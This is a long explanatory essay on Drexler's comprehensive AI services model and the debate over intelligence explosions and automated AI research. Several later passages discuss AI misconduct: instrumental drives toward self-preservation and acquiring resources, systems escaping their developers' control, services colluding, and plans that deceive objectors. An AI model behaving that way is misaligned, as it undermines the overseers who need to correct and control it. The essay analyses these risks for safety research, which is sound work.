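# How advanced AI emerges from incremental development, and what that implies for strategy

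## What are development-oriented models of AI?

Development-oriented models explain advanced artificial intelligence as the product of research, engineering, testing and deployment by many people using many tools. In these accounts, thousands of programs, researchers and trained models improve one another, and AI itself takes over more and more of the work. The rival accounts, breakthrough models, attribute most of the advance to one discovery or one system, typically a program that rewrites its own code, gets better at rewriting it, and soon outstrips everyone else. The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave the fullest statement of a development-oriented model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), but the disagreement began with an argument from the 1960s.

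### The intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good made that argument in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need to make. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), but nobody did.

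The argument does not specify how long each generation of machines would take to design the next, which could be a week or a decade. It also does not require a single machine to do the designing. An industry of machines, none remarkable alone, would satisfy the premises equally well.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for the single-machine scenario in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky distinguished the process that makes improvements from the thing it improves. Natural selection produced cats and people, but with rare exceptions, such as the origin of sexual reproduction, its products didn't change how selection itself worked. People then invented writing and science, but their brains stayed much the same. He argued that an AI that understood its own source code would have no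 such fixed part, since each improvement would also make it better at improving itself.

He illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. A labourer who pushes it at constant speed covers distance in proportion to time. If the barrow's speed instead rises in proportion to the distance already travelled, the distance grows exponentially. Yudkowsky expected an AI that applies its ideas to its own design to follow either a flat curve, if it is too weak to make useful changes, or a steep rise that the debaters called "foom".

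The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "crossover" for the point after which a system's own work, rather than its makers', drives most of its improvement. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely, and that in a quicker one the leading project could get far enough ahead to have no serious rival.

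### Hanson's objection

Hanson began his case against this by imagining a company, UberTool Corp, that finds a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. The company keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build still better ones. In 1968 his group gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the group had dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a key idea. He wrote that useful tools also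 need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds, or a single mind, would not have the same need.

Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". Engelbart's tools did not change the brains of the engineers who used them, so Yudkowsky did not consider the loop recursive enough to count. This is a fair reply to the analogy, and one failed research group is weak evidence anyway. But Hanson also had arguments that do not depend on Engelbart.

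One disagreement was over how much growth Yudkowsky was predicting. Hanson took him to mean that a single AI might go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. Hanson estimated that this would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, so the AI's capability would have to double at least every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that the figure was wrong. He had in mind some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude until it mastered molecular nanotechnology, and further growth after that.

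Hanson also distrusted the growth mathematics. Equations for two quantities that speed each other up will predict infinite growth if they leave out diminishing returns and all other factors. In real economies, dozens of factors develop together, some holding others back, and they usually produce steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later retelling of the debate, illustrates the sort of change Hanson expected with a chain of inventions in which mechanical gears made the steam engine possible and the steam engine made the railway possible.

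Much of the dispute is about what Hanson calls "lumpiness", which Bergal (2019), reporting a conversation with him, explains as the extent to which AI advances through a few big improvements or a steady series of small ones. If a few deep insights account for most of the progress, one team can find them first and keep them secret. If progress depends on a large number of details, other people will always have most of them, and a secretive team loses more by its isolation than it gains. Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights, while Hanson held nearly the reverse. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that gives fifteen reasons for doubt, among them that sixty years of AI research had shown only modest gains from high-level architecture and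 that better algorithms seemed to follow better hardware. Hanson also compared the scenario to the plot of a super-villain comic. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited were much weaker than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Yudkowsky and Hanson interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. Human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, yet only humans build technological civilisations. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that small changes in the design of a mind can have enormous effects. Hanson credits culture, arguing that once people could copy one another's discoveries, the discoveries accumulated without any individual brain having to be much better. He therefore sees the human case as an example of progress spread over many minds. In 2008, no AI system was capable enough to test either interpretation.

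### Drexler's alternative

Drexler, who made his name in nanotechnology, discussed AI safety with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990 but, by his own account, put off writing up the ideas for decades. Between December 2016 and November 2018 he circulated them as a series of Google Docs, largely in reply to discussions among AI safety researchers. He summarised them for a general audience in a London talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018). In January 2019 the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he and Bostrom both worked, published the documents as a technical report with the same title. The report still reads like a collection, with overlapping sections and shifting terminology, for which Drexler apologises in the preface.

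By "development-oriented" Drexler means that the analysis starts from how AI systems are produced, which is through research and development (R&D), the work of finding new methods and turning them into tested products. In AI, this work consists of many separate tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. People can automate these tasks one by one, and Drexler expects the automation to feed back into faster progress. He thus keeps Good's intelligence explosion but drops the single machine that was supposed to drive it. He calls it a "questionable" assumption that recursive improvement, in which better AI speeds the development of still better AI, has to take place inside one system.

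"Path-dependent" here means that the danger a powerful system poses depends on what else exists when someone switches it on. For example, a highly capable AI trying to break into the world's computer networks would face a much harder task if other advanced AI had already spent years finding and repairing their weaknesses than if only human engineers had built the defences. Drexler expects AI to have strengthened the defences first, because he thinks broad AI capabilities will come before any self-improving agent. He does not rule out a break in the trend, but he advises treating present trends both as the baseline for projections and as the setting in which any break would occur.

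In Drexler's account, the process mainly produces services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, using limited resources and time. His standard example is translation, where the system receives text, returns it in another language, and is then finished. The client can also be another program, as when the route planner in a self-driving car uses the part that recognises pedestrians. Drexler uses "agent" loosely to mean a system that is best understood as directed toward goals, and that plans and acts in the world. The self-driving car as a whole is an agent, and it also provides a service. He admits that no sharp line separates agents from other systems.

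Drexler thinks the world can do without the AGI agent, a single system of general ability that pursues its own goals. In its place he puts comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a pool of services wide enough to cover almost any task. The pool is general because it includes the service of developing new services. When a client needs something that no existing system can do, other systems build one that can. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, calls the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". It is a forecast of how AI will develop and also a recommendation to keep developing it that way, and evidence for the forecast does not necessarily support the recommendation.

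In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post from February 2019, Hanson noted that Drexler was also arguing against lumpiness, but in tasks rather than in innovation. Hanson doubts that a few inventions will supply most of the progress, while Drexler doubts that one system needs to perform most of the work. One of them could be right and the other wrong. For example, a foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The same language model may translate contracts, write software and answer customers' complaints, so the tasks are concentrated in one system, although its makers may have arrived at it through thousands of small improvements.

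Foundation models also need a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI. A laboratory that uses its chips for a months-long training run cannot also use them to serve customers or test new ideas during that time. Because only a few organisations can pay for enough chips, advances can be concentrated among them even when the underlying ideas come from all over the world.

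### Gradual, fast, distributed, safe

Under Drexler's model, incremental progress could still be fast, narrowly shared or harmful. Whether progress is gradual, whether it is fast, whether it is spread over many systems and whether it is safe are separate questions that call for different evidence. For instance, a record of past performance can reveal jumps, but it can't show who controls the systems or how those in control will use them.

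Gradual growth can be very fast. A quantity that doubles every month grows without jumps, yet after a year it is 4,096 times as large. Drexler writes that developing comprehensive services requires no technological discontinuities, meaning jumps that equal many years of progress at the earlier rate, but he still calls the improvement "potentially swift". Progress can also be slow overall despite a jump, if one discovery brings ten years' progress in an afternoon and the field then makes none for twenty years.

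The speed of an advance does not determine how many systems share in it either. Hanson expected explosive growth without a single runaway machine behind it. He extrapolated from the earlier transitions to farming and industry, and Yudkowsky described the result as an economy that doubles every month, compared with about every fifteen years for the recent world economy. Yudkowsky wrote that a takeoff lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting days, provided that a single project stayed ahead. When Hanson objected that the world might notice after a year and destroy the AI, Yudkowsky answered that projects have kept secrets for two years before. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which again starts from Good's paragraph, has a section on whether an intelligence explosion would be local or distributed.

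"Spread over many systems" is ambiguous, because many systems can have one owner. A company might run ten thousand specialised programs in its own data centres, none of them able to do much alone, and still hold more power than any competitor. Drexler says automated research is compatible with either strong or weak centralisation.

Safety is the conclusion that development-oriented models support least. Drexler warns that advanced services could strengthen people who intend harm, and that someone may well build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. In his London talk he named instability as the greatest threat of the next ten or twenty years, by which he meant AI propaganda that swings elections, an arms race that leads to war, and hacking systems released against the computers a society depends on. All of these could come about through steady progress in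 ordinary products. Yudkowsky, by contrast, placed his hopes in an abrupt and concentrated takeoff, though he expected one to go badly by default. The outcome he wanted was a "foom" by an AI whose makers had understood it well enough to guarantee that its values would survive a billion rounds of self-modification.

These distinctions matter for macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect the long-term future of civilisation. A typical problem is whether to spend a limited budget on defences against engineered diseases or on limiting access to the tools for making them. Gradual progress would give people facing such a choice some experience with weaker tools before stronger ones arrive. If progress is also fast, they may have only months to use that experience.

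## How could automating AI research step by step lead to superintelligent capabilities?

Drexler's argument that ordinary research work could produce an intelligence explosion has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research and development that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research and development.

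The conclusion follows from the premises, and the claim that AI researchers do human tasks is true almost by definition. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that AI can come to do all human tasks, which Drexler introduces with "by hypothesis" and does not try to prove. He is writing for readers who already take advanced AI seriously, and he asks them to apply the assumption to AI research as well as to driving and translation. Someone who thinks some human work will always be beyond machines can still accept a weaker version, in which AI does whatever parts of AI research it can and people do the rest.

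Some of this automation had already begun when Drexler wrote. By 2017 researchers had programs that searched for better neural-network designs, training algorithms and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment to a model during training). People still had to define the range of options each program searched, and Drexler expected this and other fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. He still thought partial automation was important because it let researchers test their ideas sooner and combine them with other people's.

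Many AI researchers expect a similar path. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, most of them from leading AI companies and universities. Seventeen described AI that first helps with programming, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The sample probably leans toward people who take the idea seriously, since the interviewers found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk.

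### What else an explosion requires

Automating AI research does not necessarily lead to explosive progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that AI can assist research, that better AI gives better assistance, and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. A programming assistant that saves a researcher two hours a day is evidence only for the first claim, unless those two hours help its successor arrive sooner or work better, which would be evidence of a feedback loop.

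To speed up research, time saved on one task also has to shorten the whole cycle. If an experiment takes one day to code and thirty days to run, instant coding makes the cycle only about 3 per cent shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time taken by one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". Its mathematics implies that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time falls rapidly toward zero, although growth that doesn't approach infinity at a finite date can still be faster than exponential. Some steps are physical and hard to shorten this much. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which covers the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, gives the example of manufacturing better chips.

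New ideas may also become harder to find as a field matures. Each round of improvement would then have to increase research ability enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to sceptics by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, argues that the evidence from machine learning makes strong growth plausible.

Finally, automated research needs a way to tell whether a change was an improvement. A laboratory that can generate a thousand new training methods a day gains little if it can properly test only ten of them. *From AGI to ASI* gives this as a reason self-improvement might fizzle out, since evaluation methods may not scale fast enough at the quality required.

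### Research, development and application

Drexler describes AI work as a pipeline. Research produces general-purpose components, such as a type of neural network or a method for training one. In the development stage, engineers combine some of these components with existing resources, train the resulting system on data for a particular task, measure its performance and revise it. Once the application is in use, its developers monitor it, collect feedback and release upgrades.

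A phone app that identifies plant diseases from photographs might start with a network that can learn to recognise images, built by researchers who were not thinking about plants. The app's developers then train the network on pictures of diseased leaves and check its answers against those of botanists. When farmers complain that the app confuses two kinds of mildew, the developers add more pictures of mildew for the next version.

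Products from every stage of the pipeline can be used in further research. Researchers can use a better training method in their next experiment as soon as they find it. AI development also produces what Drexler calls "AI builders", systems that carry out development work, so progress in development yields better builders. Some applications are research tools too. A coding assistant that a company sells to banks can also write code for the company's own laboratory. The plant app contributes little to research beyond photographs and revenue, so a boom in similar apps would not speed up the loop much.

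Drexler expects the pipeline to keep this structure as AI takes over more of the work. People would gradually move from writing code to describing what they want and judging the results. He also thinks basic research could run fast with very little human intervention, because a new training method has no effect on the world until someone builds it into an application.

### Recursive improvement without a self

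AI technology can speed up its own development without any individual system modifying itself. A chip-design program might help engineers produce a faster chip, a laboratory might use the chip to train a better coding model, and programmers at a third company might use that model to write a better chip-design program. Each program in this loop stays the same from its release until its replacement.

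This kind of loop is one reason Drexler expects broad AI capabilities to come before any self-improving agent. An AI that could redesign itself would have to be very good at AI development, and its developers would already have used weaker versions for particular jobs in their existing pipeline. Research would therefore have accelerated before the agent was ready. Packing the whole process into one agent would not make it any easier, since drawing a boundary around a system "does not simplify its contents". This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's scenario as long as skill at AI research builds up gradually, since a sudden jump would leave developers no useful weaker versions to put to work.

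People use the term "self-improvement" for very different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists programs that revise their own answers, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that conduct AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves "recursive self-improvement" in *When AI builds itself* for an AI that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says that AI has not reached that point.

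Rewriting an agent's code already works on a small scale. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one AI agent edits the code of another. The agent being edited attempts a set of programming and machine-learning tasks on a fixed budget. The editing agent looks at the results and proposes a change, which the system keeps only if the revised agent does better on hidden test data. In eight days the editor proposed 99 changes and the system kept seven, which raised the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

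Even here, it is hard to identify a "self" that is being improved. The engineers' agent did the editing, it ran on a different language model from the agent it edited, and neither language model changed. Srikanth and colleagues also had one of the improved agents do the editing. It found further improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was a better editor than the engineers' agent. AIDE² is therefore evidence that AI can improve a research agent several times in a row, but not yet that these improvements make later ones come faster.

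Drexler restated his argument in 2025 in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, which says that recursive improvement is already under way across the whole field, in its early stages. He calls the mechanism friction reduction. For instance, training a neural network requires gradients, which indicate how to adjust each of its parameters. Researchers used to derive the formulas by hand for every new family of models, which was slow and error-prone. Once Theano and similar software automated this, many more people could build networks and try unusual designs. Better methods of choosing hyperparameters have likewise often made the search at least ten times more efficient than it is with naive methods.

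*The Reality of Recursive Improvement* says that relaxing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, but that breaking all of them "would mean a revolution". Coordinating the tools is itself a task AI can take over, so no single tool has to be general. Drexler now also assigns a large role to language models, which can understand a request, choose the right tools and review the results. The essay explains how tools could speed up research but doesn't measure how much they have. A program that finds relevant papers in a second saves researchers effort, but it may not make the next generation of AI arrive any sooner.

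### Learning and competence

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the same system both learns and acts on the world. Drexler thinks the word "intelligence" encourages people to conflate the ability to learn with the ability to act. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, he could still solve difficult problems, and we would still call him intelligent.

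This separation is normal for software. Developers train a model, fix its parameters and release copies that can work without learning anything further. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel regards this as a weakness of current AI. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments where models practice using a web browser or Excel before their release. Patel argues that this effort would be pointless if AI that learns the way people do were close.

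The separation's compensating advantage is that many copies can contribute to the same training. Developers can pool the records of all their deployed systems, train one improved version on them and send it to every user. A surgeon, by contrast, learns mostly from her own operations and can't copy her skill to a colleague. Drexler points out that with N systems in use, the time needed to gather a given amount of experience falls as 1/N. Each system's share of the training cost also falls as 1/N.

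Suppose a self-driving system needs data from 100 million kilometres of driving, and each car covers 15,000 kilometres a year. One car would take about 6,700 years to collect the data, while a fleet of 100,000 would take 24 days. Tesla was producing about that many cars with self-driving hardware each year when Drexler wrote. If training on the data costs $50 million, each car's share is $500 in a fleet of 100,000 and $50 in a fleet of a million.

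The fleet also helps with rare events. A single car would meet a dangerous situation that arises once in ten million kilometres about once in 670 years, but some car in the fleet would meet it every two or three days. If the developers correct the fault as soon as it appears, any particular car has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the one to encounter it. The fleet also makes human supervision affordable. Owners would soon give up if they had to teach their own cars about every new kind of roadworks, but a company can pay someone to teach the whole fleet once.

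The 1/N rule applies to the quantity of experience. It doesn't guarantee variety, since 100,000 cars in California will learn very little about snow. It also doesn't shorten experience that has to happen in sequence. A thousand copies of a program could each manage a shop for a day, but that wouldn't show whether a five-year plan works. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI designs experiments, makes the same point about research. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but it still needs time to learn from one round of results before it plans the next.

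### General intelligence as a service

Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. Not speaking Finnish doesn't make a person less intelligent, because she could learn it. By the same reasoning, his pool of services is general even if it doesn't yet have a system for some task. To produce one, some services would discuss the client's needs and propose designs, others would build and train the system, and others would look for faults and test it before release.

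Drexler sees no important difference between learning to do something and building a system that does it, because in software a new skill can go into a new program without changing the system that built the program. But a person who learns Finnish has to add the skill to the same head as all their old ones.

His argument uses this definition to get from AI research to superintelligence. If AI becomes better than people at developing AI, and AI development can produce a system for any task, then the pool as a whole can reach a superhuman level at any task. But the three-step argument starts from the premise that AI can come to do all human tasks, and its conclusion is that AI can do AI research. Arguing from automated AI research to everything else would be circular if it relied on the same premise. It requires a separate reason to think that the builders could get the examples and tests they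 need for each new task.

The definition also sets no limit on how long it takes to build a new service. A pool of services that needed three weeks of data collection and training to learn an office's filing system would be general in Drexler's sense, but few offices would want it, because a new employee can learn the system in an afternoon.

### Work that does not divide into tasks

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to Drexler's services model in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), arguing that many complex tasks "don't easily decompose into separable subtasks". His example was writing the post itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing.

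Ngo allowed that an advanced AI could have parts, but he thought that parts whose roles people had specified, or could even understand, would perform much worse than whatever structure a system developed in training. By 2019, networks that learned a whole task were already outperforming systems that engineers had assembled piece by piece.

Drexler replies, in effect, that a system confined to one task can miss things that are easy to learn elsewhere. A self-driving car trained only on roads will have few examples of a child running after a ball, while a model of human behaviour also trained on playgrounds will have many. The car's designers would therefore do well to include such a model as a component.

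Jaffe and Sherburn recently tested whether dividing research between AI models makes it worse. They normally have one model design the experiments and another write the code, so for comparison they had Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs alone. The division did not detectably hurt the research. Efficiency, where 1 is the level of the best human experts, was 0.84 with the division and 0.80 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. The divided version cost nearly twice as much in model fees, at $190 per run against $101. Experiment design and coding may be unusually easy to separate, since human laboratories often divide them between people too.

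The automation argument holds even if research can't be divided into small tasks. If having an idea and testing it can't be separated, a single capable model can do both, and research will still speed up. Ngo's objection is a bigger problem for Drexler's hope that people will be able to inspect the separate parts and understand what each one does.

### Judgement that researchers cannot spell out

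Much of a good researcher's skill is tacit. She may sense that an experiment is not worth running, or that a surprising result comes from a bug, without being able to state a rule that a programmer could implement. AI researchers call this skill "taste", and humans might still have to supply it after AI has taken over all the coding.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this automation on eight problems in AI development. Models and 24 human experts proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing time, an estimated advantage of 2.3 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

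The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. They found none in the experts' submissions either, so the test does not show that people were more inventive than the models.

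Those tests gave models a problem to solve, whereas *IdeaTaste* (2026) examines how well models choose what to work on. Six models read the research literature as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers published in 2026. The models took up many of the same topics and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them furthest below the human papers on chance of success. The proposals that matched no human paper received the worst ratings. Without those ratings, the lack of overlap would be weak evidence of poor judgment, since a brilliant proposal might also match no paper. The comparison may still be a little unfair to the models, because people tend to publish the ideas that worked.

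Machine learning may be able to acquire tacit skill, because it doesn't require people to state the rules. Models can recognise faces, for example, though nobody can write down exactly how to do it. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) examines records of AI agents working on long tasks, finds points where an agent could have gone in either of two directions, and uses the later record to label the better one. It reports that models can learn this kind of judgement through training and then succeed at more tasks. A laboratory that runs thousands of automated experiments could collect more of these decision points in a month than a scientist meets in her career. This works best for choices that soon prove right or wrong, since a decision to spend ten years on an unfashionable theory takes a decade to produce one data point.

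### Reed's objection

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Tom Reed accepts that AI may take over AI research completely, but argues that this would still not lead quickly to superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed predicts that automated researchers confined to a data centre would produce AI with better and better test scores but little new ability to do anything outside it.

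Reed's main premise is that AI systems become good at what they get to practise. Programming is unusual because the internet contains an enormous amount of actual code, while for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that no public archive shows, step by step, how founders persuaded investors to fund their companies. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary without showing it any games.

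Reed argues that even if future AI learns much more from each example, this won't help when there are no examples at all. The automated researchers could try to simulate the missing experience, but he doubts that they could tell a good simulation from a bad one without access to the real task. He cites the programming test SWE-bench, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an AI grader accepts. He thinks the problem is worse in markets, because what customers want becomes known only through what they choose. Before a product is on sale, the data do not exist, so no simulator can recover them.

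It might also be enough for the AI to leave the data centre ignorant but able to learn extremely fast. Reed objects that the AI's makers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning algorithm was best.

Reed's conclusion is partly compatible with Drexler's model. Reed thinks superintelligence will come through the laborious deployment of AI across the economy, and Drexler's pipeline includes deployment, with applications sending their experience back to the developers. The 1/N rule shows how this could go quickly. In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" once AI can learn on the job as people do. Copies across the economy would pool what they learned, and he thinks the explosion could happen even without further progress in algorithms. Reed's objection is therefore much stronger against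 a secret explosion in a single building than against a fast one.

However, companies may not deploy their best systems widely. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected AI companies to keep models internal if they can do AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. The usual reasons for expecting internal use were that a release would help rivals and that companies would not have enough computing power to serve customers too. If Reed is right, a company that kept these models internal would give up the experience it needed to make its AI good at anything besides AI research.

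His premise about practice may also be too strong. After AIDE² had revised its agent on programming and machine-learning tasks, Srikanth and colleagues tried the revised versions on the physics code of a weather-forecasting model, which was unlike any of those tasks. Some of the study's largest gains came from this test. But the agents could measure how accurate each forecast was, and the jobs Reed has in mind rarely come with a score. Jaffe and Sherburn partly tested this by hiding the scoring method for four of their problems. The models usually made up their own tests, and were roughly half as efficient. With only four problems the drop was not statistically significant, but if it is real, AI research can continue without a clear score, only less efficiently.

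Humans are the best counterexample to the claim that a learner needs practice in a field before it can become good there quickly. Evolution shaped the human brain in a world without law firms or venture capital, yet people learn to work in both within a few years. Evolution did have a rich variety of real problems to work with, as Reed would point out, but they did not include the jobs people do now, so a learning algorithm can evidently succeed far outside the conditions that produced it. It is unknown whether automated researchers could find an equally good algorithm using only software, mathematics, games and simulations. If they did, their AI would still have to spend time in hospitals and boardrooms to become expert there, although each copy could start with what all the others had learned.

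## Would this path produce services or autonomous agents?

Developers who had automated AI research would still have to decide what to build with it. Drexler describes two common reasons for expecting an AGI agent. A self-improving AI might become one even if nobody intended it, or such an agent might be so useful that nobody could resist building it. The first reason is much weaker if recursive improvement doesn't require a single system that improves itself. Drexler responds to the second by arguing that AGI agents "offer no compelling value", because services could do everything people would want the agent for.

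His argument starts with customers, who want AI to do particular jobs, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and to do them well, reliably and cheaply. No single job requires every ability, and when a new job requires a new ability, the development services can supply it. An AGI agent would need the same machinery inside it, so anyone who could build the agent could build the services instead, and more easily, because they could make and test the parts separately.

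Drexler defines the pool of services as fully general, so by definition an agent can't offer a service that the pool lacks. But the pool might still be slower, more expensive or worse than a single agent, and most of his critics focus on this possibility.

### Broad knowledge and a narrow task

Drexler argues that broad knowledge would not by itself make a superintelligent service dangerous. His standard example is translation. To translate anything well, a system would need to understand chemistry textbooks, jokes about football and the motives of characters in novels. But its task would still be to turn one sequence of characters into another, which Drexler writes as T :: string → string. Extra knowledge improves the output without giving the system anything else to do.

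Google's translation software already worked somewhat like this when Drexler wrote. Researchers had trained one model on twelve language pairs, and it did nearly as well as the best models trained on a single pair. Sentences in different languages with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside the model. It had apparently learned something about meaning as well as vocabulary, but it used what it had learned only to translate.

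Drexler expects the pressure for efficiency to keep services narrow. Training that penalises a translation system for using computing time will tend to eliminate any planning that does not improve the translation. He compares this to vehicle design, where a race car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. However, a developer who rewards only quality does not apply this pressure. Efficiency also does not remove an ability that is useful for many of a system's tasks, as planning is for a general assistant.

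Translation is also an unusually favourable example for services, because the system can finish each text and move to the next without retaining anything, whereas managing a hospital means acting for months and dealing with the results. Drexler expects many other tasks to follow the translation model, but he calls their full range an open question.

### Goals that end

Under Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Minsky had earlier made a similar point in his conversations with Drexler, noting that an AI with the modest goal of playing the best possible chess could pursue it by turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery.

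Drexler replies with Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a superintelligent system could have the goal of translating one sentence. It would gain nothing by acquiring more computers next year, because it would have finished by then. Bostrom's argument applies to agents whose goals concern the future, but Drexler thinks people can divide most useful work into tasks with a limited scope and a deadline.

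This is a good argument that high intelligence doesn't have to lead to power-seeking, but it assumes that developers get the bounded goal they intended. In a summary that shares the title of Drexler's report, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) worries about systems that learn or plan while in use. For example, a system trained by trial and reward might use an external memory to carry out plans its developers never tested. So Drexler's separation of learning from competence helps only if developers maintain it.

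In the discussion below his summary, Shah suggested, as a reason for optimism, that a system would need practice to become good at escaping its developers' control. A clumsy first attempt wouldn't help with its task, so training would discourage further attempts. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, replied that a really intelligent system could carry out a complicated new plan correctly the first time. Shah's argument is therefore stronger for systems that learn mainly by practice than for systems that can reason their way to a new skill.

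### When services act together

Drexler concedes that no sharp line separates services from agents, and that advanced services would make AGI agents easier to build. He also thinks someone will probably build them unless others actively prevent it. Even if no one decides to build an agent, a group of connected services might begin to behave like one.

He denies that this would happen automatically. In decision theory, an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a single quantity, utility. A group of such agents need not do so. Its members may compete for the same job or criticise one another's proposals, and there is no standard way to combine their preferences. A client can also consult one service without the others, which would be impossible if they were a single agent.

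But a group of services can drift in a direction that nobody chose. Suppose a news site uses one service to promote the stories that get the most clicks, another to write headlines like those of the promoted stories, and a third to move the reporting budget toward popular subjects. Each does a limited job, yet together they could turn the site toward outrage almost as steadily as an agent with that goal.

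Drexler calls such tendencies "tropisms", the botanical word for movements such as a plant's growth toward light. People keep software that is useful and give more resources to services that earn money, so a pool of services will tend to preserve itself and grow. Drexler compares it to an economy, which develops better technology without having a will. Because the news site's services have no will either, they would not try to stop an editor from switching them off. This may change, though. Evolution produced agents that plan from ancestors that could not, and Drexler gives this as a reason to take the unintended emergence of agents seriously.

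Services might also collude. Drexler thinks this is easy to prevent if they are numerous and diverse, don't remember earlier encounters and know little about one another's circumstances. Any one of several critics could then expose a deceptive answer. A company that used copies of one model for every role would lose much of this protection.

People could also connect services into an agent on purpose. In the same discussion, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, asked why someone couldn't link a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, then connect both to the internet. Writing a plan to cure cancer is a bounded task, but the plan might take decades to carry out and involve deceiving anyone who would object. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan may well use the AI that wrote it, since a capable AI is one of the most effective resources its owner has.

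Shah answered that any dangerous aims would then be in the plan, where people could find them before anyone carried it out. This helps only if someone reads and understands the plan, and Dai was imagining a builder in a hurry who had removed the human-readable version. Peter McCluskey, a blogger who also reviewed Drexler's report, thought Drexler was relying on fairly responsible organisations to develop strong planning services first and restrict access to them. McCluskey found this plausible but considered it one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

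### One system or many

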